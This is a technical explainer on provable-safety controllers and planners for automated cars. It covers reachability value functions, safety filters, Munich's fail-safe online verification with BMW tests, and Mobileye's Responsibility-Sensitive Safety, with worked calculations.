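While *V* is above 0.05 m, the tracking controller simply follows the planner's trajectory. Once *V* falls to 0.05 m or less, the controller may use only controls from this set:

U(x) = { u_R | min over u_H of ∇V(x) · f(x, u_R, u_H) ≥ 0 }

The function *f* gives the rate at which the relative state changes, and ∇*V* is the gradient of *V*, which shows how *V* varies with each of the seven numbers. Their product is the rate at which *V* changes. A control is allowed if *V* will not fall even when the other driver makes the most damaging move available.

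Earlier controllers of this type switched to the single control that raises *V* fastest, usually the hardest possible braking or steering. Leung and colleagues observed that any of several controls will often stop *V* from falling. Their controller uses the one that best follows the planned trajectory, so X1 departs from the plan only as far as safety requires.

To solve this problem 100 times a second, the controller has to simplify it. It replaces the true boundary of the allowed set with a straight line, which can allow some controls outside the set. To make up for such approximations, it also applies the restriction to the next three steps (30 ms). It can break the restriction at a heavy penalty, because otherwise the problem might have no solution. The software therefore treats keeping an escape route as a very strong preference.

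### How the three controllers compared

The person driving the virtual car was told to be careless and swerved blindly into X1's path. Leung and colleagues compared their controller with one that only tracked the planned trajectory and one that switched to the optimal avoidance control. They ran trials with X1 and also simulated all three controllers from the moment *V* first dropped below 0.05 m, keeping the planned trajectory fixed.

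| Controller | Response to the swerve | Safety, scored by *V* | Smoothness, scored by g-forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking only | none until a new plan arrives | lowest, and varied with the situation | highest |
| Switching | heavy braking and a sharp swerve far outside the lane | highest | lowest |
| Constrained | swerved or braked as far as necessary | almost as high as switching | almost as high as tracking only |

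The constrained controller completed the lane swap despite the swerve. The safety scores, which measure how far and for how long *V* was negative, need some caution. *V* comes from the same table that two of the controllers use to make decisions, so any error in the table affects both the driving and the scores. The switching controller is also designed to raise *V* as fast as possible.

A separate simulation gives stronger evidence for considering every move the other car could make. Leung and colleagues gave a controller a single prediction, that the other car would hold its speed and heading. When that car curved towards X1's lane, X1 reached a state from which escape was no longer guaranteed, and the cars collided. The constrained controller avoided the collision in the same situation.

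In the trials with the small radio-controlled car, X1 swerved gently to avoid it, despite imperfect lidar measurements. Leung and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

### Why *V* still fell below zero

*V* fell below zero in every case, on the track and in simulation, even with the switching controller. In theory, this can't happen to a car that starts with a positive *V* and always uses an allowed control. In one trial, *V* went from about 0.5 m to −0.3 m within a few tenths of a second, which meant that a perfect attacker could then have made the cars overlap by 30 cm. X1 avoided a collision because the person with the joystick was only careless and wasn't trying to cause one.

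Leung and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the steering. For their table, they assumed that X1 could set its wheels to any angle instantly, but turning them from one extreme to the other takes about 2 s. The table therefore includes escape routes that the real car is too slow to use. A delay has the same effect in the braking example. With a gap of 8 m, *V* is 2.5 m, which looks safe. But if the brakes take 0.3 s to respond, X1 travels another 3.6 m and hits the car ahead.

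The coarse grid may have contributed too. Its points are 2.5 m apart along the road and 0.83 m apart across it, and the computer estimates *V* between them. Those are wide gaps for a controller that has to act at 0.05 m.

Stepping in earlier, at a threshold above about 0.5 m, might give the steering enough time. But *V* is only about 0.5 m when the two cars start side by side, so a higher threshold would push X1 out of its lane at the start and prevent it from swapping lanes with even a careful driver.

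The table also errs in the opposite direction by assuming that the other car can change the curvature of its path instantly, which makes that car seem more dangerous than it is. In some simulations, X1 swerved away from a car that was staying in its lane. This extra caution does not reliably make up for the slow steering, because the two errors are largest in different situations.

The proper solution is to include the steering angle as an eighth variable, and perhaps the other car's rate of turn as a ninth. Computing time is proportional to the number of grid points, so with nine points for each added variable, the 70-hour calculation would take 26 days with one extra variable and almost eight months with two.

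### What else the guarantee assumes

The calculation without a time limit works only if the other car is no more capable than X1. Leung and colleagues gave both cars the same limits on power, steering and friction. If the other car were faster, a determined driver could eventually catch X1 from any distance, and the avoid set might grow without bound. The researchers suggest setting a time limit in such cases, but the guarantee then holds only for that long. Their table stops at 12 m/s, so it does not cover a merge at motorway speed.

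The table assumes a known level of friction between the tyres and the road. On a wet surface, X1 would brake and turn less sharply than calculated, and *V* would be too high. The same problem shortened the time for stopping on the slip road, but here it affects every escape route.

The experiment also involves only one other car. For several cars, Leung and colleagues propose computing *V* for each separately and using the lowest value. That may not be enough when X1 is between two cars. It can escape the one on its left by moving right and the one on its right by moving left, so both values can be positive even if X1 has no escape when the two cars close in together. Avride's software had a related defect that could steer a car away from one conflict and into an occupied lane.

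In some of the faster trials, X1 swerved smoothly but went completely outside the lanes. The researchers then simulated a wall at the edge of the road. They first tried to keep X1 away from it by adding a second value function for X1 and the wall. X1 avoided the wall, but it reacted only at the last moment, braking almost to a stop and then turning its wheels as far as they would go. Requiring the whole planned trajectory to stay clear of the wall worked much better, and X1 steered smoothly back onto the road. Leung and colleagues recommend that approach for anything that does not move, since its future position is known.

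The restrictions for the car and the wall can also apply at the same time. Each may allow some controls, but there may be none that satisfies both. Leung and colleagues accept that absolute safety may be impossible on a crowded road. They suggest that *V* should then measure how severe a collision would be, so that a car that cannot avoid one at least chooses a slower impact or a glancing blow.

Most drivers are not trying to crash. Zheng and colleagues note that planning for the worst case can make a car so defensive that it freezes in dense traffic.

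### Safety filters and barrier functions

Engineers now call this type of controller a safety filter. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide it into a fallback policy that keeps the car safe, a monitor that checks each proposed action, and a rule for changing actions that fail the check. They also describe a weakness of filters that switch abruptly to the fallback. If the planner keeps steering towards the edge of the safe set, the filter keeps switching on and off, and the car moves erratically.

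A control barrier function is a common way to avoid this. It is a function *h* that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge, and the filter allows only controls that satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero at the edge and grows with *h*, so the car may approach the edge quickly when it is far away but must slow down as it gets closer. For example, if *h* is a distance in metres and α(*h*) is 3*h*, then *h* may shrink by up to 3 m/s at 1 m from the edge, but by only 0.3 m/s at 0.1 m. The filter picks the permitted control closest to the planner's. Corrections can therefore begin early and stay small, whereas Leung and colleagues' restriction takes effect only when *V* falls to 5 cm.

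It is hard to find a valid *h* for a car with limited brakes and steering. For example, distance to the car ahead is not enough on its own, because it ignores speed. According to Zheng and colleagues, an invalid function can leave the filter with no permitted control during an aggressive cut-in.

### Filters built around a known fallback

Engineers can avoid searching for *h* by choosing a backup policy, a fixed fallback such as braking to a standstill, and counting a state as safe if the policy leads from that state to a terminal set. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of using this idea.

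Model predictive shielding simulates one more step of the planner's action followed by the backup policy. If the result is safe, the car takes the step. Otherwise, it immediately switches to the backup policy. Gatekeeper runs the same test but looks for the longest time the car can follow the planner before switching. A backup control barrier function uses the simulated backup manoeuvre to define a safe set, then changes the planner's control only as much as needed to keep the car in that set.

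If the backup policy is to stop, shielding and gatekeeper would treat a turn across oncoming traffic differently. Shielding would hold the car at the edge of the oncoming lane, because one more step followed by a stop would leave it in the way. Gatekeeper could let the car go if the simulation showed it crossing completely and stopping safely on the far side. The car would then depend on its prediction of the oncoming traffic for the whole crossing, during which it could no longer stop safely.

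Kim and colleagues identify a common reason why these filters are conservative. Like the stopping test on the slip road, the filters count a state as safe only if the backup manoeuvre would work from it, even if carrying on would be safe.

Researchers have already applied backup policies to other vehicles. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a filter for an F-16 jet that blends the commands of a human or AI pilot with those of a backup controller, which takes over completely at the edge of the safe set. For connected cars, *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) uses full braking along the planned route as the backup policy. Its filter checks what would happen if every vehicle braked this way after the next step. Connected cars can agree to brake together, but a human driver in the next lane may not brake with them, so the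 filter would need an assumption about the worst that driver might do, as in the Stanford experiment.

The original approach is still in use. *DualShield* (2026), a planner for driving among human drivers, also computes its value function in advance, treating the automated car and another vehicle as opponents.

### Learned value functions and what remains unproved

Neural networks can avoid the need for the enormous grid. Sahin and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the Stanford experiment, trained a network to estimate *V* for a car that must stay inside a corridor. Their model has eight variables, including the steering angle, and limits how fast the steering can move, so it includes the delay that the Stanford table left out. The network also takes the road's friction as an input, so it can adjust the safe set to the surface.

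The researchers tested the filter on a full-size car on a closed circuit, with a professional driver trying to leave the corridor. The filter kept the car inside in every session, at speeds of up to 20.8 m/s and accelerations close to 1 g. It changed the driver's commands 84% of the time, and near the edge it often steered in the opposite direction to the driver.

The result still depends on knowing the friction. In simulation, the car always stayed inside the corridor when the filter had the correct value. When the true coefficient was 0.72 and the filter assumed 0.92, the car left the corridor in 73% of trials. When the filter assumed 0.52, the car left in 17%, because unnecessary corrections could push it out. The tests on the real circuit covered only errors of up to 0.12, all on dry pavement, and the car stayed inside.

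Sahin and colleagues call their network an "uncertified certificate". The exact solution of the equation proves that an escape route exists, but a network only approximates that solution and may be wrong in places. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, warn that learned safe sets can be too optimistic. They use sampled cases to calculate a probabilistic guarantee, which they tested in simulated drone races. The guarantee limits how common errors are likely to be, but a worst-case opponent would look for the states where the network is wrong.

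Even an exact value function loses part of its guarantee on a real computer, which can change the controls only at intervals. The car may leave the safe set before the filter can act. In *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, Borquez (2026) simulated a slow robot among obstacles with updates every 0.1 to 0.4 s. A filter that switched at the exact edge of the safe set kept the robot safe in only 5 to 11 of 100 runs. Switching one update earlier, based on the worst the robot could do in that time, raised this to between 67 and 86. Borquez attributes the remaining failures to the value function, which still assumes that the controls can change continuously.

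X1 was much less prone to this problem because its controller ran every 0.01 s. A 0.8 m drop in *V* over 0.3 s is less than 3 cm per update, which is within the 5 cm buffer. The slow steering was a much bigger problem for X1.

Sahin and colleagues had no other vehicle in their tests. To repeat the lane swap, they would have to add the other car's position, heading and speed to their model, and train the network against a driver who could use all three to force a collision. Zheng and colleagues consider it an open problem to prove that such a network is safe.

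## Munich's fail-safe planner: a verified stop behind every manoeuvre

A planner from the Technical University of Munich lets an automated car begin a manoeuvre only after computing a fallback that avoids every place another road user could legally be. It considers only legal behaviour, whereas the Stanford controller allowed for anything the other car could physically do, including an attack.

The planner repeats this check for each new plan while the car is driving. Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that engineers could not check all traffic situations in advance, because each one is different and grouping similar ones would still leave too many.

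### From an emergency stop to a lasting guarantee

In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) compared the space an automated car would occupy with the space other vehicles could reach. They counted a plan as safe if the two never overlapped, and tried the method on a car at Carnegie Mellon University. The space other vehicles could reach grows quickly, so a planner may reject one plan after another until the car has nothing safe to follow.

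*Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Magdici and Althoff, 2016) presents a planner that adds a second trajectory to the usual plan. It first computes a comfortable trajectory for the next 5 s, assuming the most likely behaviour of the vehicle ahead. It then computes an emergency manoeuvre that stops the car while avoiding every position the other vehicle could reach. If the planner cannot find a new pair, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre it already has.

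Magdici and Althoff tested this in simulation, using vehicle movements recorded on a Los Angeles freeway. The automated car started at 20 m/s, 37 m behind a vehicle doing 13.5 m/s. After 4.5 s, the slower vehicle unexpectedly steered left towards the car. The car crashed when its planner considered only the other vehicle's most likely movement, but avoided the collision when the planner kept an emergency manoeuvre in reserve.

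This first version computed the other vehicle's possible positions only 1 s ahead. A car at 20 m/s takes 2 s to stop even at 10 m/s², the hardest braking the simulation allowed, so the planner did not check the end of the stop. It also ignored vehicles behind the car, on the grounds that their drivers are responsible for not hitting it.

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff removed the time limit by requiring every fallback to end in a state that stays safe indefinitely. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2020) presents the method as a safety layer that engineers can add to an existing planner. The method aims for "legal safety", meaning that the automated car never causes an accident, whatever other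 road users do within the traffic rules.

### One planning cycle

Each cycle starts with a set-based prediction. For every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, the program computes a forward reachable set, which covers everywhere they could lawfully go. It assumes that vehicles do not reverse or leave the road, and that they stay within limits on speed and acceleration. The traffic rules come from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Where the program has to approximate, it overestimates the sets so that they still contain every lawful movement.

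The planner then takes the nominal plan, which can come from any source because the safety layer does not rely on it being sensible. *SanDRA* (2025), for example, applies the same kind of check to a language model's choice of what the car should do next.

A nominal plan usually avoids only the most likely movements of other road users, so its later part often runs through space that someone could lawfully occupy. The planner therefore looks for the last moment along the plan at which the car could still escape to safety, which Pek and Althoff call the time-to-react. It keeps the part of the plan before that moment and discards the rest.

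The planner attaches a fallback to this first part. It tries braking first, since passengers generally prefer that to a swerve. If braking alone would not keep the car out of the predicted sets, it calculates how hard the car would have to steer to reach the next lane in time and how much grip that would leave for braking. It plans the speed before the steering. Both problems are convex, so a computer can solve them quickly without getting stuck on a poor solution.

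The car may follow the combined trajectory only if both parts pass. If the planner finds no valid fallback, the car keeps to the trajectory verified in the previous cycle, including its fallback. The car can resume normal driving as soon as the planner verifies a new plan, often long before the fallback brings it to a stop.

### Why a safe plan always exists

Pek and Althoff prove by induction that the car always has a safe plan. The car starts at a standstill and stays there if the planner cannot verify its first plan, so it is safe in the first cycle.

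Suppose the car is following a verified trajectory in cycle *k*. If the planner verifies a new trajectory in cycle *k* + 1, the car switches to it and is safe. If not, the car continues with the trajectory from cycle *k*, whose fallback leads to a state in which it can remain safe. Safety in one cycle therefore implies safety in the next, and so in every later cycle.

The second possibility works only if the old fallback is still valid when the car needs it. It will be valid if everyone has obeyed the rules, because the earlier prediction already included every lawful movement. New measurements can narrow the predicted sets, but a law-abiding driver will still be inside the original ones.

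This gives the planner recursive feasibility without requiring it to succeed every time. If the solver fails or the nominal planner produces an unusable trajectory, the car already has a safe one to follow. The proof still depends on the sensors detecting everyone in view and the car following its trajectory closely enough. Pek and Althoff suggest enlarging the obstacles to allow for tracking errors.

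### When a car behind another vehicle is safe for good

The state at the end of each fallback must belong to what Pek and Althoff call the invariably safe set:

S(t) = { x ∈ F(t) | ∀ t′ > t, χ(t′, x, Φ) ∈ F(t′) }

*F*(*t*) is the set of states in which the car does not overlap any space that other road users could occupy at time *t*. Φ is a rule for driving the car, such as braking whenever the vehicle ahead brakes. χ(*t*′, *x*, Φ) is the state the car reaches at time *t*′ if it starts in state *x* and follows that rule. A state is invariably safe if the rule keeps the car clear of others from then on. This is the same idea as the viability kernel, except that the permitted states change as the traffic moves.

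Computing the whole set would take too long on the road, so the planner uses a part of it that has a simple formula. When following another vehicle, the car is in an invariably safe state if the gap is at least

Δ = v²/(2a) + vδ − v_b²/(2a_b)

Here *v* is the car's speed, *a* its braking and δ its delay, while *v*_b and *a*_b are the speed and braking of the vehicle ahead. The first two terms are the car's stopping distance, and the last is the distance the vehicle ahead covers if it brakes as hard as it can. This formula applies when the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the car. Otherwise the two may come closest while both are still moving, so Pek and Althoff use a different formula.

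In the BMW tests, the car could brake at up to 4 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 s, and the prediction assumed other vehicles could brake at up to 5 m/s². If the car is following another vehicle and both are travelling at 20 m/s, the car covers 6 m during the delay and 50 m while braking, and the vehicle ahead can stop in 40 m. The gap must therefore be at least 50 m + 6 m − 40 m = 16 m, compared with 6 m if both can brake equally hard.

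A smaller gap can also be safe if the next lane is free, because the car can swerve instead. At Pek and Althoff's limit of 8 m/s² for sideways acceleration, the car crosses a 3.5 m lane in about 1.2 s, including the delay. In that time, it closes the gap to a vehicle braking at 5 m/s² by only 3.8 m. But swerving this hard uses most of a dry road's grip, and the planner must still find a trajectory that straightens the car in its new lane.

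On a motorway, a car can also remain safe without stopping. *SanDRA* gives the example of handing control, at the end of the planned trajectory, to an adaptive cruise control system that has been proved correct. Such a system adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead.

### Changing lanes in front of a driver who accelerates

While the car stays in its lane, the planner ignores vehicles behind it in that lane because the law requires their drivers to keep their distance. When the car changes lanes, the planner must also keep it clear of vehicles coming up behind in the new lane.

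Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s in the right-hand lane and wants to move left. The left lane is empty ahead, but another vehicle in that lane is 20 m behind, also doing 20 m/s. The car will reach the lane marking after 2 s and be fully in the left lane after 4 s. The prediction allows for the other driver accelerating at up to 2 m/s².

The planner also needs to leave that driver enough room once the car has moved over. Assume this means room to slow to 20 m/s after a 1 s reaction, braking at 4 m/s². (Companies and regulators have set their own figures for the braking a merging car may demand.)

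The planner cannot verify the whole lane change at first, because by the time the car is in the left lane, the other vehicle could have gained 16 m and be going 8 m/s faster. Its driver would then have a gap of 4 m but need 16 m. The planner can verify the first 2 s, in which the car only drifts towards the marking. The fallback is to straighten up and stay in the right-hand lane, which works as long as the car is at least 16 m behind any vehicle there.

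One second later, the planner checks again. If the other driver has held 20 m/s, the gap is still 20 m and the car needs only 3 s more. In that time the other vehicle could gain at most 9 m and be 6 m/s faster, which would leave a gap of 11 m when 10.5 m is enough. The planner therefore verifies the lane change, which already allows for the driver accelerating. Once the car has crossed the marking, its fallback is to finish moving over, since braking there would bring the other vehicle closer.

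If the driver has been accelerating at 2 m/s², the gap has shrunk to 19 m. The other vehicle is already 2 m/s faster and could gain another 15 m, which again leaves 4 m where 16 m is needed. The planner rejects the lane change, and the car straightens up in its own lane, having never left it. The car planned only as far as it could guarantee safety, so it could observe what the other driver did without depending on it.

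The gap this requires depends heavily on the limits that the prediction places on the other vehicle. If that vehicle could accelerate at 5 m/s², as the BMW tests assumed, the car would need about 66 m at the second check. If the prediction also assumed that the vehicle kept to a speed limit of 25 m/s (90 km/h), about 21 m would be enough, which means much of the method's efficiency comes from assuming that other drivers obey the law.

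### Tests with a BMW 7-series

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series. For one, they wrote a deliberately bad nominal planner that chose random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored obstacles. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle. After 7 s, at the point of no return, the fallback took over and braked the car to a standstill just in front of the dummy. Checking the plan took 13 ms.

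In another test, a simulated vehicle cut in front of the car and braked hard. The car, travelling at about 12.5 m/s, swerved onto the shoulder. It could start this swerve one planning step (0.25 s) later than it could have started braking. In a third test, a foam pedestrian stood at the roadside and the software simulated it walking into the lane. The car swerved into the next lane and then stopped. The checks in these two tests took 26 ms and 23 ms, and the car's sideways acceleration peaked at 4.8 m/s².

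The car remained safe in all 127 experiments. These show that a real car can drive the fallbacks and that the computer can find them in time. They are weaker evidence about perception, because the software generated the movements of the other vehicle and the pedestrian.

The researchers wanted to find out how often the fallback would interrupt ordinary driving, so they recorded four trips by a human driver on a 17 km route between two BMW sites in the Munich area on an afternoon in March 2019. They then ran the planner on the recordings, treating the driver's steering and pedal inputs at each moment as the nominal plan. Prediction took 20.1 ms on average, and computing the fallback took 16.1 ms.

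On the trip with the most interventions, the planner found a fallback in 6,056 of 6,157 attempts. In the other 101 (1.64%), it would have overruled the driver. The researchers reviewed these cases by hand.

| Reason for intervening | Cases | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
| Uncertain measurements of the surroundings | 18 | justified |
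| Pedestrian suddenly entering the lane | 3 | justified |
| No right-of-way rules in the prediction | 33 | false alarm |
| Solver failed although the situation was safe | 14 | false alarm |
| Vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | false alarm |

The researchers count 47 interventions as justified, but 18 of these involved only uncertainty about the car's surroundings. The other 29 involved a driver following too closely or a pedestrian in the road. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by 30%. That may go unnoticed on a city street, but it would be more serious halfway through a merge.

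Pek's doctoral thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), which is behind much of this work, also covers left turns and lane changes in dense urban traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories in every scenario, including some where a machine-learning system supplied the nominal plan. Althoff said in a TUM press release, *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, that the simulations had shown no loss of driving performance. The 54 false alarms on the Munich trip suggest a small loss in practice, though better maps and software could prevent many of them.

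### When other people break the law

Legal safety would have prevented Google's 2016 crash. The bus driver was legally allowed to hold his speed, so the prediction would have included the bus's path past the sandbags. The planner would have found no verified way to pull out in front of the bus, so the Lexus would have waited.

The guarantee does not cover other drivers who break traffic rules. In the lane change above, a planner that relied on others obeying the speed limit would move over with a gap of 21 m. A driver who ignored the limit and kept accelerating at 5 m/s² would close that gap in about 2.9 s and hit the car just before it had finished moving over. Pek and Althoff accept this, writing that if a collision occurs, it will be possible to prove that someone else violated the traffic rules. Such proof matters for liability and for approving these cars, but it does not protect the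 people inside.

Once a vehicle breaks one of the assumed rules, the program stops applying that rule to it, so the predicted set for a speeding vehicle grows in the next cycle. This helps when the offence starts early or far away, but it comes too late if the old fallback already runs through space that the vehicle was not supposed to reach.

The false alarms at junctions arose because the prediction lacked right-of-way rules, so it included oncoming vehicles turning across the BMW's path even when they had to give way. Adding the rules would remove a third of the interventions on that trip, but the planner would then no longer prepare for a driver who should yield and does not. Such failures to yield are a common cause of crashes at junctions, and the car needs a fallback for them.

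Regulators could choose a middle course, for instance by requiring planners to expect moderate speeding. Pek and Althoff point out that the planner adapts automatically if authorities extend the definition of lawful behaviour, since only the predicted sets change. Larger sets would protect the car against more offences but make it wait for longer gaps.

### Road users the car cannot see

Pek and Althoff also assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view, so the planner needs another rule for vehicles hidden behind a lorry or over the top of a hill. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) cite several crashes involving hidden road users, including one in February 2024 in which a Waymo car in San Francisco hit a cyclist who had been hidden by a delivery truck.

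The planner assumes any stretch of road it cannot see might contain a vehicle, either standing still or moving at any lawful speed. It builds a tree of possible speed profiles for the next 5 s and rebuilds it every 0.2 s. Each branch must pass two tests. In the "hope" test, the car must not hit anyone if visible vehicles move as predicted and no hidden one appears. In the "prepare" test, at the end of each segment, the car must still be able to stop safely whatever the visible and hidden vehicles did.

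Among the branches that pass, the planner picks the one that would give the smoothest drive and stay closest to the desired speed if the hopeful prediction comes true. It uses the worst case only to rule out branches.

The planner applies the second test to both present and future points on the road, accounting for how far the car will be able to see from each. Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching a crest at 14 m/s and aiming for 15 m/s. Its view ahead shrank from 50 m to 15 m. With braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 s, a car at 15 m/s needs 25.5 m to stop. To stop within 15 m, it can travel no faster than about 11.3 m/s.

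They compared three planners in two cases, one with an empty road beyond the crest and one with a stationary vehicle hidden there. The first planner, which used only the hopeful test, kept its speed up and could not stop in time when the vehicle came into view.

The second added a safety filter that checked for hidden vehicles but did not influence the plan in advance. Nothing changed for 2 s, then the car braked as in an emergency, whether or not a hidden vehicle was there. It stopped in time when there was one, but on the empty road it accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again.

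The full planner slowed smoothly before the crest, so it could stop for the hidden vehicle and never needed the filter. The comparison shows why the nominal planner should account for the fallback. A filter alone can keep the car safe, but it tends to act at the last moment, and braking hard for an empty road is unpleasant for passengers and risky if someone is following closely.

Nyberg and colleagues assume that the car starts in a safe state and perfectly perceives everything in view, that hidden traffic obeys the rules, and that the reachable sets are never too small. They tested only speed control in a single lane, with all other traffic ahead of the car. A lane change would be harder, because a vehicle hidden behind a lorry in the next lane could approach from the rear.

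Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, consider such large sets for hidden traffic too conservative. They assume that a hidden vehicle holds a constant speed between zero and a maximum, and use this assumption to set speed limits for two trajectories that share an initial segment, one to explore the junction and one as the fallback.

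### Learning how a particular driver behaves

Even when the car can see everyone, the predicted sets may leave it no room. If another vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s², its possible positions span 48 m after 4 s. The Munich planner therefore verifies only a short stretch at a time. This keeps the car safe, but in dense traffic it may wait a long time in its own lane.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Non-Conservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, make the sets smaller by estimating how hard each driver tends to accelerate, brake and steer. Their planner begins by assuming gentle driving, with accelerations of at most 0.2 m/s² forwards or backwards and 0.1 m/s² sideways. Under these limits, another vehicle's possible positions after 4 s span only 3.2 m along the road.

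The planner represents these limits as an ellipse of possible accelerations. Whenever it observes an acceleration outside the ellipse, it computes the smallest ellipse that contains both the old one and the new observation. It then recalculates where the other vehicle could go, so it soon leaves more room around a driver who weaves or brakes sharply than around a steady one.

At each step, the planner computes two trajectories that share their first 0.4 s. The nominal trajectory assumes that other vehicles hold their speed, and the fallback avoids the learned sets. The researchers tested the planner in simulation on a cut-in from recorded motorway traffic. A vehicle began to change lanes, paused, and then moved over abruptly as the automated car approached at 20 m/s. They varied the initial distance and ran each planner 33 times.

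| Planner | Runs with a collision | Smallest distance to another vehicle | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned sets with a fallback | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.3 m/s |
| Fixed worst-case sets with a fallback | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.8 m/s |
| Learned sets, single trajectory | 0% | 5.61 m | 14.3 m/s |
| Constant-speed prediction, same optimiser | 27% | 0.31 m | 19.9 m/s |
| Constant-speed prediction, earlier planner | 18% | 0.35 m | 20.2 m/s |

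With learned sets and a fallback, the car drove almost as fast as it did with the planners that sometimes crashed. Much of that speed was due to the fallback. With learned sets but only one trajectory, the car was the slowest of all, because that trajectory had to suit everything the other driver might do. But all 33 runs were variations on a single cut-in, so the absence of collisions is little evidence of how the planner would perform in other situations. The researchers also tested the planner at a simulated junction and with one-tenth-scale cars, one of which they modified to drive erratically.

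An important weakness of the learning is that the ellipse can grow but never shrink, so the planner's assumptions are most optimistic for drivers it has only just begun to observe. Yang and colleagues note that engineers can start with the worst case instead. That would restore the protection, but the planner would have nothing left to learn, so the car would drive as cautiously as with fixed sets.

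The proof that a safe plan will continue to exist requires the other driver to stay within the learned limits. It also requires the time between successive updates to be longer than the planning horizon, which was 4 s in the tests. If a driver who has been gentle suddenly cuts in, that breaks the first condition and triggers an update, so the proof no longer applies when the car is most likely to need its fallback.

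## How much braking a merging car may demand: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and UN Regulation 157

A car that moves in front of another vehicle may force the driver behind to brake. In the Munich lane-change example, the automated car left that driver enough room to take 1 s to react and then brake at 4 m/s². Two published rules set figures like these. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and UN Regulation 157 covers automated driving on motorways.

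The two rules can require very different gaps. For a car merging at 25 m/s in front of a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s, RSS with typical values requires about 120 m, while the regulation accepts about 31 m.

### Mobileye's safe distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that test driving alone cannot show that an automated car is safe enough. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, engineers would need about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and they would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

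Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore wanted rules that engineers could prove a car follows. They started from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Drivers cannot prepare for everything. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the vehicles around it from hitting it. Drivers therefore rely on reasonable assumptions about each other, and RSS expresses those assumptions as numbers.

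The basic rule gives the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

The rear car's speed is *v*_r and the front car's is *v*_f. The response time ρ is the longest the rear car may take to start braking, and *a* is the most it may accelerate in that time. It must then brake at *b*_r or harder. The front car may brake at up to *b*_f. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

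As in the Munich planner's formula, the gap is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's, but RSS also allows for the rear car to accelerate before it responds. When a car merges, the rear car is usually someone else's, so ρ, *a* and *b*_r must describe a human driver.

Suppose the car merges at 25 m/s in front of a vehicle doing 30 m/s. Suppose also that the driver behind takes 1 s to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the merging car can brake at 8 m/s². The safe distance is 30 m + 1 m + 128 m − 39 m, or about 120 m.

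If the gap is smaller than this, the rear car must make what RSS calls a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b*_r or harder until the distance is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than *b*_f.

### Which car has to give way

Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the road and across it, so RSS also defines a safe sideways distance:

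d_side = μ + s₁ + s₂, where s = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b)

Here *s* is how far each car could still drift towards the other before it stops moving sideways. It depends on the car's current sideways speed *v* and on limits for its sideways acceleration *a* and braking *b*. The margin μ allows for the slight swaying of a car keeping to its lane.

Suppose the response time is 1 s, the limits are 0.2 m/s² for acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for braking, and μ is 10 cm. Two cars keeping to their lanes then need 35 cm between them, or 2.2 m if one moves towards the other at 1 m/s. Cars side by side in adjacent lanes are about 1.6 m apart, so a car changing lanes at that speed would break the rule before leaving its own lane.

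The situation is dangerous when the cars are too close both along the road and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If the cars were already in the same lane and the gap between them then became too short, the rear car must brake. If they were already too close along the road and one began to move over, that car must stop moving sideways.

Under this rule, a merging car that starts to move over when the vehicle behind is 50 m away and the safe distance is 120 m must break off the lane change as soon as the sideways distance becomes unsafe. If the gap is 130 m, the car can complete the lane change, and the driver behind must brake if the gap later shrinks below the safe distance. Google's Lexus and the Avride cars that moved towards vehicles alongside them would have had to stop moving sideways, whatever their software predicted.

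RSS also needs a priority rule for cars joining from a slip road or side road. If it treated a side road as part of the main road, a car approaching a stop sign would appear to be moving sideways at high speed, and traffic on the main road would have to slow for it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore give one route priority. A car on the other route may still merge if the vehicle with priority can stop in time, an allowance they consider crucial in dense traffic.

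One principle of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is "Right-of-way is given, not taken". A merging car cannot claim a place that it has no right to. Another RSS rule requires drivers to avoid any accident they can without causing another, so even a car with priority has to avoid someone who fails to yield, if it can.

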